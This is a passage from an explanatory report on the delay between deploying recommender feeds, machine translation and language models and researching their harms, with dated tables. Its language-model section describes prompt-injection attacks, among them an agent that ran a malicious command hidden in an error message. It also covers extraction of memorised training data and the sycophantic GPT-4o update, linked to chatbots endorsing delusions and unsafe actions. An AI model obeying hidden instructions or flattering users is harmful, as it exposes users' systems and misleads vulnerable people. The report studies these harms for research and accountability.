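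Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found more evidence that feeds affect political attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) had 1,256 people install a browser extension that moved hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts up or down their feeds for ten days. Seeing fewer such posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned about 5,000 X users to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some issues, while switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

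#### Why a null result may not settle the question

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that short trials like Meta's can miss large effects. Narayanan and Orben are among the co-authors. They give four reasons:

- **Effects on groups differ from effects on individuals.** In an earlier Facebook experiment, a message about voting produced 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends. A trial that compared only individuals would have missed most of the effect.
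- **Removing a cause may not undo its effect.** Someone who stops using a language app for a week hardly gets worse at the language, but this doesn't mean that the app taught them nothing. Gauthier and colleagues' one-way result fits this argument well.
- **Effects can change direction over time.** Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial could make smoking look healthy.
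- **The comparison leaks.** People with a chronological feed still see posts that their friends found through the algorithm and shared, so the two groups differ less than they should.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect these problems to push most estimates towards zero, though they accept that some could be too high. They recommend longer trials that assign whole communities or networks of friends to one feed, as companies have long done when testing their own products.

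Researchers who think the harms are overstated can reply that a flaw that might hide an effect isn't evidence that the effect exists, and that if every null result can be explained away, no trial could ever clear a platform. On mental health, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski point out that studies following people over time also tend to find small or mixed effects, and that journals' preference for positive findings probably inflates the published effects. Other changes, such as economic conditions and greater willingness to diagnose mental illness, could explain part of the trend among young people. They also warn that policies based on overstated evidence can themselves cause harm.

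Both sides have a point, because they are partly answering different questions. Meta's trial is good evidence that switching one adult to a chronological feed for three months has little effect on that person's politics, but poor evidence of how fifteen years of ranked feeds affected a whole country. There is no similar country without ranked feeds to use as a comparison.

### What a delay means when the first result is disputed

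The delay to first measurement (L₁) is easy to interpret for the Netflix data. Anyone could download the file and rerun the attack, so the first paper more or less settled whether the harm was possible. For radicalisation, O'Callaghan and colleagues' preprint puts L₁ at about five years, but the question was still open a decade later.

For disputed harms, L₁ gives the date of the first serious attempt to find an answer, not the date when the answer was known. A second interval should run from deployment until independent studies using different methods broadly agree. Narrowing of political views, radicalisation and adolescent mental health are all still censored cases on that measure. A well-supported finding of no harm should also end the interval, since parents and regulators need that finding as much as a finding of harm.

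A long delay can also make a question permanently impossible to answer. Chen and colleagues' data come from 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' records go back to 2016, but no comparable study covers the system that O'Callaghan and colleagues examined in 2013, and outsiders can no longer test it.

In the table, intervals from Amazon (1998) and YouTube (2008) are again differences between calendar years.

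| Harm | Milestone | Date | Counted from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake ratings | Resnick and colleagues discuss dishonest ratings | 1994 | Amazon | −4 years |
| | O'Mahony and colleagues test an attack | September 2002 | Amazon | 4 years |
| Loss of privacy | Frankowski and colleagues identify MovieLens users | August 2006 | Netflix data release | −2 months |
| | Narayanan and Shmatikov's preprint | 18 October 2006 | Netflix data release | 16 days |
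| | FTC letter confirms the second contest's suspension | 12 March 2010 | Netflix data release | 3.4 years |
| Unequal results | Ekstrand and colleagues compare groups | February 2018 | Amazon | 20 years |
| Narrower views | Resnick and colleagues warn of "tribes" | 1994 | Amazon | −4 years |
| | Fleder and colleagues test music buyers | 2010 | Amazon | 12 years |
| | Pariser's book | May 2011 | News Feed (2006) | 4.7 years |
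| | Bakshy and colleagues measure political news | May 2015 | News Feed (2006) | 8.7 years |
| Radicalisation | O'Callaghan and colleagues' preprint | August 2013 | YouTube | 5 years |
| | Tufekci's warning | March 2018 | YouTube | 10 years |
| | YouTube announces fewer "borderline" recommendations | January 2019 | YouTube | 11 years |
| | Ribeiro and colleagues' preprint | August 2019 | YouTube | 11 years |
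| Adolescent mental health | Pediatricians' warning | March 2011 | News Feed (2006) | 4.6 years |
| | Twenge and colleagues' survey analysis (screen time) | November 2017 | News Feed (2006) | 11.2 years |
| | Wall Street Journal's audit of TikTok | December 2021 | TikTok merger (2018) | 3.4 years |

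## How far did research trail machine translation?

Outsiders can test machine translation much more easily than YouTube's recommendations, since anyone can type a sentence into a free website and read the result. Even so, the first large count of how often Google Translate produced "he" rather than "she" came more than twelve years after the service launched.

### From the Air Force to the web

By February 1964, the US Air Force had a machine in full operation translating Russian, according to the National Academies' *Machine Translation at the Foreign Technology Division, U.S. Air Force Systems Command*. The Air Force began using Systran, a commercial system, in 1969, according to its founder, Toma (1976). NASA adopted Systran later, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976. Another paper by Toma (1976) quotes an Air Force official as saying that nearly half of the 15 million words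 translated had gone out without human editing.

These readers were specialists. The public got free translation on 9 December 1997, when the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish, which ran on Systran. Google Translate followed on 28 April 2006. There is no record of when it passed a million users, but Google reported more than 200 million monthly users in April 2012. Its launch is therefore a reasonable, if slightly early, date for the start of wide use.

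On 27 September 2016 Google announced that it had begun translating with neural networks, starting with Chinese to English. Its older method assembled a translation from phrases found in human translations. A neural network takes in the whole sentence and produces the translation piece by piece, which usually makes the result much more fluent.

### How a translator chooses "he" or "she"

Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it", so *O bir doktor* can mean either "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor". English normally requires a choice, so a translation program uses the text it was trained on to estimate which pronoun is more likely.

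Suppose a translation program gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%. If it always picks the more likely word, it will write "he" every time, turning a 70:30 split in the training text into 100:0 in the translations. If "she" is more likely for the Turkish word *hemşire* (nurse), every nurse becomes "she". In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that the usual way of searching for the most likely sentence favours the more common, masculine pronouns, while drawing words at random according to their probabilities does not.

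Translation programs also make the plainer mistake of writing "he" when the text has already identified a woman. Balancing the number of men and women in the training text would not fix this. As Schiebinger points out in *Machine Translation*, the program would then give both women and men the wrong pronoun at random. To get pronouns right, it has to work out who each person in the text is.

### Warnings before measurements

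Savoldi and colleagues trace the first account of the problem to a 2004 paper by Anke Frank and colleagues, who checked English–German translations by hand and found many errors in gender agreement. Frank and colleagues treated these errors as failures of grammar. Thurmair (2006) took a similar view of the sentence "Anna Frank was a teacher", which a program can translate correctly into German only if it recognises Anna as a woman's name. He proposed better software for recognising names.

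The historian of science Londa Schiebinger treated gender errors in translation as a question of fairness. When she put Spanish newspaper interviews with her through Google Translate, it repeatedly called her "he". In July 2012 her Stanford project, Gendered Innovations, held a workshop with Google and several language-processing experts. In a March article in *Nature*, Schiebinger (2014) wrote that they listened for about 20 minutes and said "We can fix that!" She recalled in Mètode's *Interview with Londa Schiebinger* that when her team raised the error with Google, the staff said they had had no idea.

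The public warning came 7.9 years after Google Translate launched, but Google had already known about the problem for 20 months. Even Frank and colleagues' paper came 35 years after the Air Force first used Systran.

### Counting the pronouns

In August 2016, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan posted a study of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2017. The embeddings reproduced biases found in psychologists' tests of people's unconscious associations, according to *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024). The study also gave a Turkish example from Google Translate, in which the doctor became "he" and the nurse "she". The example showed that a deployed system made this error, but not how often.

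Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, measured how often Google Translate replaced gender-neutral pronouns with gendered ones. In April 2018 they put each of 1,019 job titles from American labour statistics into a simple sentence in 12 languages with gender-neutral pronouns, then translated the sentences into English with Google Translate. The English pronoun was masculine in 58.9% of cases, feminine in 11.8% and neutral in 15.9%; the remainder contained no pronoun they could identify. For Turkish, 62.8% were masculine and 2.7% feminine.

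Prates and colleagues counted the system as biased only if it favoured men more than the job market did. Women made up about 41% of the workers in their statistics, but about 17% of the gendered pronouns were feminine. In science and engineering jobs, 71.6% of the sentences came out masculine and 4.2% feminine. American employment figures are an odd benchmark for sentences in Yoruba or Basque, but the gap is too wide for that choice to explain much of it. Few people translate a lone sentence about an unnamed engineer, so the test also differs from ordinary use.

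The first measurement of gender bias in Google Translate appeared as a preprint in September 2018, 12.4 years after the service launched. A looser definition of measurement gives an earlier date, because several studies from 2015 onwards found that translation weakened the traces of an author's gender in the writing. Those studies were mainly about style, however, and did not count how often a system translated women as men.

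*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested for a plainer mistake, getting a person's gender wrong when the text gives it. The test set, WinoMT, has 3,888 English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" most naturally refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should use the feminine *doctora*. A separate program checks the gender of the translated noun. Four commercial systems and two academic ones all made biased errors in all eight languages tested. Adding "pretty" to a job title made the systems more likely to use feminine forms, which suggests that they were relying on stereotypes instead of the grammar.

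A year later, *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) applied an extended version of WinoMT to systems entered in the field's annual competition. By then, researchers had a standard test they could rerun on each new system.

### Google's paired translations

On 6 December 2018 Google began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some gender-neutral words, as announced in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018). The feature also covered Turkish sentences, so *o bir doktor* now produced "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". In *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018), Google's engineers also used the examples of a doctor and a nurse to explain gender bias in translation.

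Google released the fix three months after Prates and colleagues' preprint, but the preprint probably did not cause it. Kuczmarski describes a company-wide effort on fairness that had run all year, and Schiebinger had told Google about the error more than six years earlier. Her workshop's optimism was partly right, since Google could fix the simplest cases once it decided to.

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that Google replaced the method in April 2020 with one that it could extend to more languages. Other errors remained, and AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* found stereotyped translations between European languages that mark gender clearly. Google often translated between these languages through English, which lost the gender because English uses "historian" for both men and women. Translating through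 English also turned the French *le chef* (the boss) into the German *der Führer*.

In February 2025, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues entered the Finnish for "he/she is a doctor" and "he/she is a nurse" together into Google Translate and DeepL. Both still returned a male doctor and a female nurse (*A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, 2025).

### How much research followed

Their 2025 review searched the main archive of language-processing papers for 2014 to 2024 and found 133 on gender in translation. The earliest dates from 2016. The annual count was 32 in 2023 and fell to 28 in 2024, probably because researchers had moved on to bias in language models more generally. The archive leaves out some work published elsewhere, including Schiebinger's article.

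The tenth study is harder to date because the answer depends on which studies count. The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues lists only six studies in its table of those that assess the bias, so on a strict count the tenth had not appeared by April 2021. If the manual analyses, test sets and attempted repairs that the survey describes are also counted, the tenth appeared in 2019. Sustained research thus began at least 13 years after Google Translate's launch.

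Almost all of this work measured errors, not their consequences. In *What the Harm?* (2024), Savoldi, Papi and colleagues asked 88 people, mostly professional translators, to correct Google's translations so that they referred to a woman or to a man. Each set of 250 sentences took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes to correct for the feminine versions and 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine, and the feminine versions needed more than three times as much editing. The usual automatic scores did not reflect these differences well. The study appeared 18 years after Google Translate's launch and was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first of its kind. The sentences were chosen because they required a gender, so the extra work would be smaller for most ordinary texts.

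### Arrests, hospitals and invented text

Other translation errors have done more serious harm to individuals. In October 2017 the newspaper *Haaretz* reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian building worker over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic beside a picture of himself with a bulldozer, and Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police released the man after several hours, and Facebook apologised.

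Medical researchers began counting translation errors earlier than researchers who studied gender. Qing Zeng-Treitler and colleagues tested Babel Fish on sentences from medical records in 2010. In December 2014 Sumant Patil and Patrick Davies reported in the *BMJ* that they had used Google Translate to translate ten medical statements into 26 languages, and that only 57.7% of the translations were correct. Google Translate turned "Your child is fitting" into Swahili for "Your child is dead".

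Elaine Khoong and colleagues published a more realistic test in February 2019. They used Google Translate on 647 sentences from the written instructions that doctors had given 100 patients leaving an emergency department. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Errors in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. These percentages are per sentence, so a patient who receives six or seven sentences faces a higher risk of at least one dangerous error.

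For asylum cases, the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and an error rate can't be calculated from anecdotes. The news site Rest of World reported in April 2023 that an American court had rejected an Afghan woman's claim partly because a translation program had changed "I" to "we" in her statement, which made it seem to contradict her interview.

Neural networks also made an old problem worse, because they can produce fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the original. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles showed this in June 2017, less than nine months after Google's announcement. When they gave the German for "Look around you" to a network trained on software manuals, it returned "Switches to paused". They used their own networks, which were of the same general kind as Google's. Research on insults took longer. Facebook apologised in January 2020 for rendering the Chinese president's name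 from Burmese as "Mr Shithole". In October 2022, Marta Costa-jussà and colleagues published a large study of abusive words added in translation, which found them in up to 5% of translations, depending on the language.

### Why the gender research took so long

Lack of access cannot explain the delay. Google Translate added Turkish in early 2009, so someone with a list of job titles could have run Prates and colleagues' test nine years sooner.

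A better explanation is that researchers cared mainly about quality. They studied machine translation itself early, and outside experts had examined the Air Force's system within about two years of its becoming fully operational. But they judged translations by overall accuracy, and a standard score counts a wrong pronoun as just one wrong word among many. Savoldi and colleagues add in their 2021 survey that a program can even score well by defaulting to "he" if the test texts are mostly about men. The focus on overall accuracy probably also delayed work on unequal results in recommender systems.

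Air Force analysts may have seen the errors and thought them harmless, since they knew they were reading raw machine output. This is less likely for the public, because people use a translator when they can't read one of the languages, so they can't see most of its mistakes. Schiebinger noticed the error in her case because the translation referred to her as a man. By her account, Google's staff had not noticed the problem.

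A shortage of recorded incidents also explains little of the lag. Gender bias attracted more than a hundred papers without a well-known case of injury, while the arrest in Israel and the asylum cases led to far less research. Incidents may matter less than how easy a harm is to test. Researchers can test pronouns with only a list of jobs and a free website, but to study asylum claims they need confidential files and people who can read both languages.

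The timing of the surge fits a wider change in attention. Within about two years, Caliskan and colleagues published their paper, *Gender Shades* came out, and press articles called Google Translate "sexist". Several groups then ran tests that had been possible for a decade, so the ease of testing doesn't explain the timing.

### Translation by language models

Researchers also quickly began studying bias in chatbot translations. In the 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues found the first signs of work on language models in 2022, and half of the 28 papers from 2024 included them. Older tests such as WinoMT also work on the new systems, so the delay for familiar translation errors is close to zero.

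Chatbots do better on some sentences. In August 2024, DeepL and Google Translate both translated an Italian sentence about a man who had always wanted to be a "sexy dancer" into German as if he were a woman, while ChatGPT and Gemini kept him male. But when asked to translate "The boy met with his partner" and "The girl met with her partner" into French, German and Italian, both chatbots made the partner a man every time.

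Chatbots can also cause harms that older translation systems could not, and the delay in studying these harms is counted from when chatbots were deployed. A chatbot may translate a letter, shorten it and soften its tone in a single step, so an omission could be a mistake or part of the summary. It may also draw on earlier conversations to guess the user's gender. Existing tests are poorly suited to such cases because 118 of the 133 papers in the review looked at sentences one at a time.

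### The intervals compared

Dates given only as a year produce intervals in whole years.

| Harm | Milestone | Date | From Babel Fish (December 1997) | From Google Translate (April 2006) | From neural translation (September 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Frank and colleagues describe the errors | 2004 | 7 years | −2 years | −12 years |
| | Schiebinger's workshop with Google | July 2012 | 14.6 years | 6.2 years | −4.2 years |
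| | Schiebinger's article in *Nature* | March 2014 | 16.2 years | 7.9 years | −2.6 years |
| | Prates and colleagues count pronouns | September 2018 | 20.7 years | 12.4 years | 1.9 years |
| | Google's paired translations | December 2018 | 21.0 years | 12.6 years | 2.2 years |
| | WinoMT | June 2019 | 21.5 years | 13.1 years | 2.7 years |
| | Tenth study, on the broad count | 2019 | 22 years | 13 years | 3 years |
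| | Savoldi and colleagues measure the extra work | October 2024 | 26.8 years | 18.4 years | 8.0 years |
| Medical errors | Zeng-Treitler and colleagues test Babel Fish | 2010 | 13 years | 4 years | −6 years |
| | Khoong and colleagues test hospital instructions | February 2019 | 21.2 years | 12.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Invented content | Koehn and Knowles test neural networks | June 2017 | 19.5 years | 11.1 years | 0.7 years |
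| Added insults | Costa-jussà and colleagues' study | October 2022 | 24.8 years | 16.4 years | 6.0 years |

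## How far did research trail language models?

Google Translate had been online for more than twelve years before anyone counted the pronouns in its translations to check for gender bias. Researchers published a bias test for GPT-2, the first language model to attract much public attention, within seven months of its release. Other harms took longer to study, especially those that develop in a chatbot's users rather than in its output.

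### From GPT-2 to agents

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released the others in stages, ending with the full model on 5 November. Anyone could download each version once it was out, so February 2019 counts as the deployment date, although most early users were programmers and researchers.

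GPT-3 followed in June 2020. OpenAI kept this model on its own servers and let selected customers connect their software to it, free at first and for a fee from October. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days and an estimated 100 million after two months, so its launch is a reasonable, if slightly early, date for the start of wide use.

Replika, a companion app that offers a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, opened to the public in November 2017 and had millions of users before ChatGPT existed. Its early versions used scripts and simpler software, and it later ran on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

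Agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, came last. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, in January 2025. *Move Fast and Mend Things*, which analysed 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, found a steep rise in worries about agents' security and privacy in early 2026. The paper links this rise to the spread of OpenClaw, a popular agent, and to a feature that let Anthropic's Claude operate a user's computer.

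### Biased text and leaked data

Peter Henderson and colleagues warned in November 2017 that chatbots trained on large collections of conversations could pick up biases and reveal private information. In September 2019 Emily Sheng and colleagues had GPT-2 complete phrases such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", and found that it described some groups systematically more favourably than others, with differences by gender, race and sexual orientation. They published their test two months before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2.

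OpenAI tested GPT-3 for gender, racial and religious bias and published the results in May 2020, two weeks before customers got access. A survey that Sheng and colleagues posted in May 2021 covered more than ten studies of bias in generated text. Sustained research on bias had therefore begun at least 18 months before ChatGPT was released.

In January 2022 OpenAI replaced the default GPT-3 models with versions further trained on people's ratings of their answers. When told to be respectful, the new versions produced about 25% less toxic text, but they did no better on tests of bias. OpenAI had partly fixed the problem ten months before it released ChatGPT. Training on people's ratings can also reward flattery, which later caused problems for OpenAI.

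Leaks of training data took longer to measure. A language model can memorise passages it was trained on. In December 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate hundreds of thousands of passages and picked out 1,800 that were suspiciously easy for the model to predict. They confirmed that 604 of these were copies of training text, some with real names, phone numbers and email addresses. The study came out 22 months after GPT-2's release but almost two years before ChatGPT. By May 2023, when Shotaro Ishihara surveyed the field, there were well over ten studies of such leaks.

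Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that a simple, repetitive request could also make ChatGPT print memorised text. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later, to give the company time to respond. In early December the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as a possible breach of its rules. Blocking one request doesn't remove the memorised text from the model.

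### Hidden instructions

When a chatbot summarises a web page, the model receives the user's request and the page as a single stream of text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from the text of the page. Someone can therefore hide an instruction in a page, an email or a file, and the model may follow it.

The programmer Simon Willison publicised a simpler form of this attack in September 2022, after people had tricked Twitter bots built on GPT-3 into ignoring their instructions. Microsoft put a chatbot that could read web pages into its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Kai Greshake and colleagues posted their study of hidden instructions 16 days later. They first tested the attack on applications they had built, and a May version of the paper showed that it also worked on Bing.

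For agents, the research came before deployment. In March 2024, ten months before OpenAI released its Operator agent, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues tested 30 language-model agents and found that one based on GPT-4 obeyed hidden instructions about 24% of the time. In July 2024, OpenAI released a model trained to prioritize developers' instructions over conflicting text from elsewhere. But the problem persists. A Reddit user quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* described a coding agent that tried to fix an error by running a malicious command in the error message, which let a hacker into the computer. Nobody has checked this story, but it matches the behavior Zhan and colleagues measured.

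### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to Ajeya Cotra, who warned in 2021 that training could produce AI systems resembling sycophants, people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy".

Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the first measurement in December 2022, 19 days after ChatGPT's launch. Their test questions began with an invented user's self-description, which hinted at the user's opinions. Larger models more often gave the answer that this user would have preferred.

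In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five chatbots from several companies. They also found that the people whose ratings were used in training tended to prefer answers that matched their own views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A company that trained a chatbot to win approval therefore had reason to expect flattery. Google researchers had already published a partial remedy that August, training models on artificial examples where the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer.

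*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 studies that measured sycophancy. Counting by first public version, the tenth appeared in September 2024. The list is only a sample, so there may have been ten such studies earlier. None of the 11 tested how people perceive sycophantic answers, which Batzner and colleagues considered a serious gap because sycophancy is by definition aimed at people.

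#### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model praised them extravagantly. A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described what had gone wrong.

To train such a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

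Before the release, OpenAI checked the model in four ways:

- **Automated tests** of mathematics, coding and general conversation looked good.
- **Safety tests** dealt mainly with malicious users and with questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

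None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. Although testers had doubts, OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for how models should behave already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. Research, a partial remedy and a company policy all existed before the update, but OpenAI had not turned any of them into a test that could stop a release.

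#### Four days or 29 months

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday, four days after it began releasing the update, it started restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The first fix for sycophancy came 29 months after ChatGPT's launch. The delay should be counted from the launch, not from the update four days before the fix, because earlier chatbots were already sycophantic. The fix removed an extreme case and left the milder sycophancy of the previous version in place.

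OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Four days of exposure for that many people comes to about 5.5 million person-years. This is an upper limit, since some would have used a different model or not opened ChatGPT on those days.

Critics disagree about why OpenAI released the update. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary of the study by Strauss and colleagues, blames competition for market share. It also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought OpenAI had made an honest technical mistake. OpenAI's account fits both views, because the mistake was technical but the company released the update despite its testers' doubts. The AI Disclosures Project also accuses OpenAI of believing it didn't need to monitor such behaviour after release. This seems to misread the company's statement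 that it had no "deployment evaluations" for sycophancy, a term that referred to checks before release. OpenAI did monitor the update after release, which is how it confirmed the problem.

#### The studies that followed

Two new tests, both described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), appeared within about five weeks of the update. SYCON Bench measures how quickly a chatbot gives up its position when a user keeps pressing, and ELEPHANT measures how much it flatters a user's self-image. The researchers had probably begun both before the update, so the short gap is weak evidence of how fast the field can respond to an incident.

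Later studies examined the effects on people, as Batzner and colleagues had wanted. Myra Cheng and colleagues, who had also developed ELEPHANT, posted a study in October 2025 that *Science* published the following year. They found that chatbots endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship, but trusted that chatbot more.

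*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Both had the same instructions on tone and style, so the researchers could separate the effects of agreement from those of friendliness. In these experiments, people who used the sycophantic version came to find dealing with other humans harder and less rewarding.

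### Emotional reliance on chatbots

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned users' statements back into questions. In 1976 he wrote that brief use of such a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His warning came 41 years before Replika, but it was too general to show which users were at risk or how to protect them.

#### Dependence

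Some early research on Replika examined the friendships people formed with it. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of studies on companion apps, describes a Norwegian project that interviewed 25 users over time. Updates and technical faults could change the chatbot's apparent personality, which left some users grieving. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues studied harm directly in December 2022, five years after Replika's launch. They analysed 582 posts from a Reddit forum and found that some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs and stayed attached even when this upset them.

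Surveys followed, including *Impact of media dependence* (Yuan, Cheng and Duan, 2024), which analysed 428 questionnaires from Replika users and found that emotional interaction with the chatbot was positively correlated with their social interaction. The review of companion apps describes the same study as evidence that dependence damages communication with other people. The two descriptions disagree, and a single survey could not show whether the chatbot affected people's social lives or their social lives affected how they used the chatbot.

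The first large experiment on ChatGPT came in March 2025, from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes how the researchers surveyed about 4,000 users and assigned another 981 people to different versions of the chatbot for 28 days. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

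OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it (cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). With the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time, that comes to about 1.2 million people.

#### Delusions

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a journal editorial whether chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, though he had no cases to support his theory. Jared Moore and colleagues published a relevant test in April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update and 2.4 years after ChatGPT's launch. They gave chatbots statements from imaginary patients, including some with delusions, and found that the chatbots often failed to respond as a good therapist would. If ChatGPT's weekly users had grown steadily from zero to 500 million by then,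 their use would have totaled about 600 million person-years. The true figure is lower because most of the growth came late.

Journalists reported delusions linked to chatbots before doctors did. From May 2025, American newspapers and magazines described people who believed, after long conversations with ChatGPT, that they had made a great discovery or awakened a conscious machine. A later medical report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had triggered the episode, so the chatbot was at most a contributing cause. In June 2026, Shah and Morrin noted that most accounts of chatbot-related delusions still came from the news media.

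The largest collection of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that gathered accounts through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, about half from the people affected and half from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians identified probable delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of these the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Four accounts described a death by suicide.

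In most of the 86 accounts that included a start date, the reported harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI released both the sycophantic update and a feature that let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations in April, but they add that the pattern may only reflect growing use. The update is a weak explanation for harm that began in August, since OpenAI had withdrawn it months earlier, while the memory feature remained. The form also opened in August 2025, so it was more likely to attract recent cases. Everyone who filled it in already believed that a chatbot had done harm, so the accounts cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

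There is still little research on delusions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles, of which 36 concerned dependence and only 7 concerned delusions or psychosis. Six of the seven were conceptual and one tested chatbots. Morrin and colleagues cite seven studies that tested or modelled how chatbots respond to delusions or other psychiatric crises, and their own analysis is the eighth. By that count, the tenth study had not appeared by September 2026, so this case is censored, though a full search might find more studies.

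#### Fixes that upset users

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and in October it changed the model's responses to users in distress.

Removing a chatbot that people depend on can hurt them. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, brought the old model back after users protested, and retired it for good in February 2026. *Move Fast and Mend Things* found about 8,500 Reddit posts grieving the loss of an AI companion, with peaks in those two months. Researchers had documented the same reaction among Replika users years earlier, so OpenAI could have anticipated it.

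#### The lawsuits

A Belgian newspaper reported in March 2023 that a man had died by suicide after talking for weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a companion app, over the death of her 14-year-old son, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

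States soon joined in. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over the chatbot in Snapchat, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

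OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average is weak evidence about the heavy users at the centre of these cases. The states' allegations are also unproven, and the states have little research on delusions to draw on beyond case reports and tests of chatbots' answers. They sued less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas a similar group of 42 attorneys general took action against Meta in 2023, 17 years after Facebook introduced News Feed.

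### Results that developers published late

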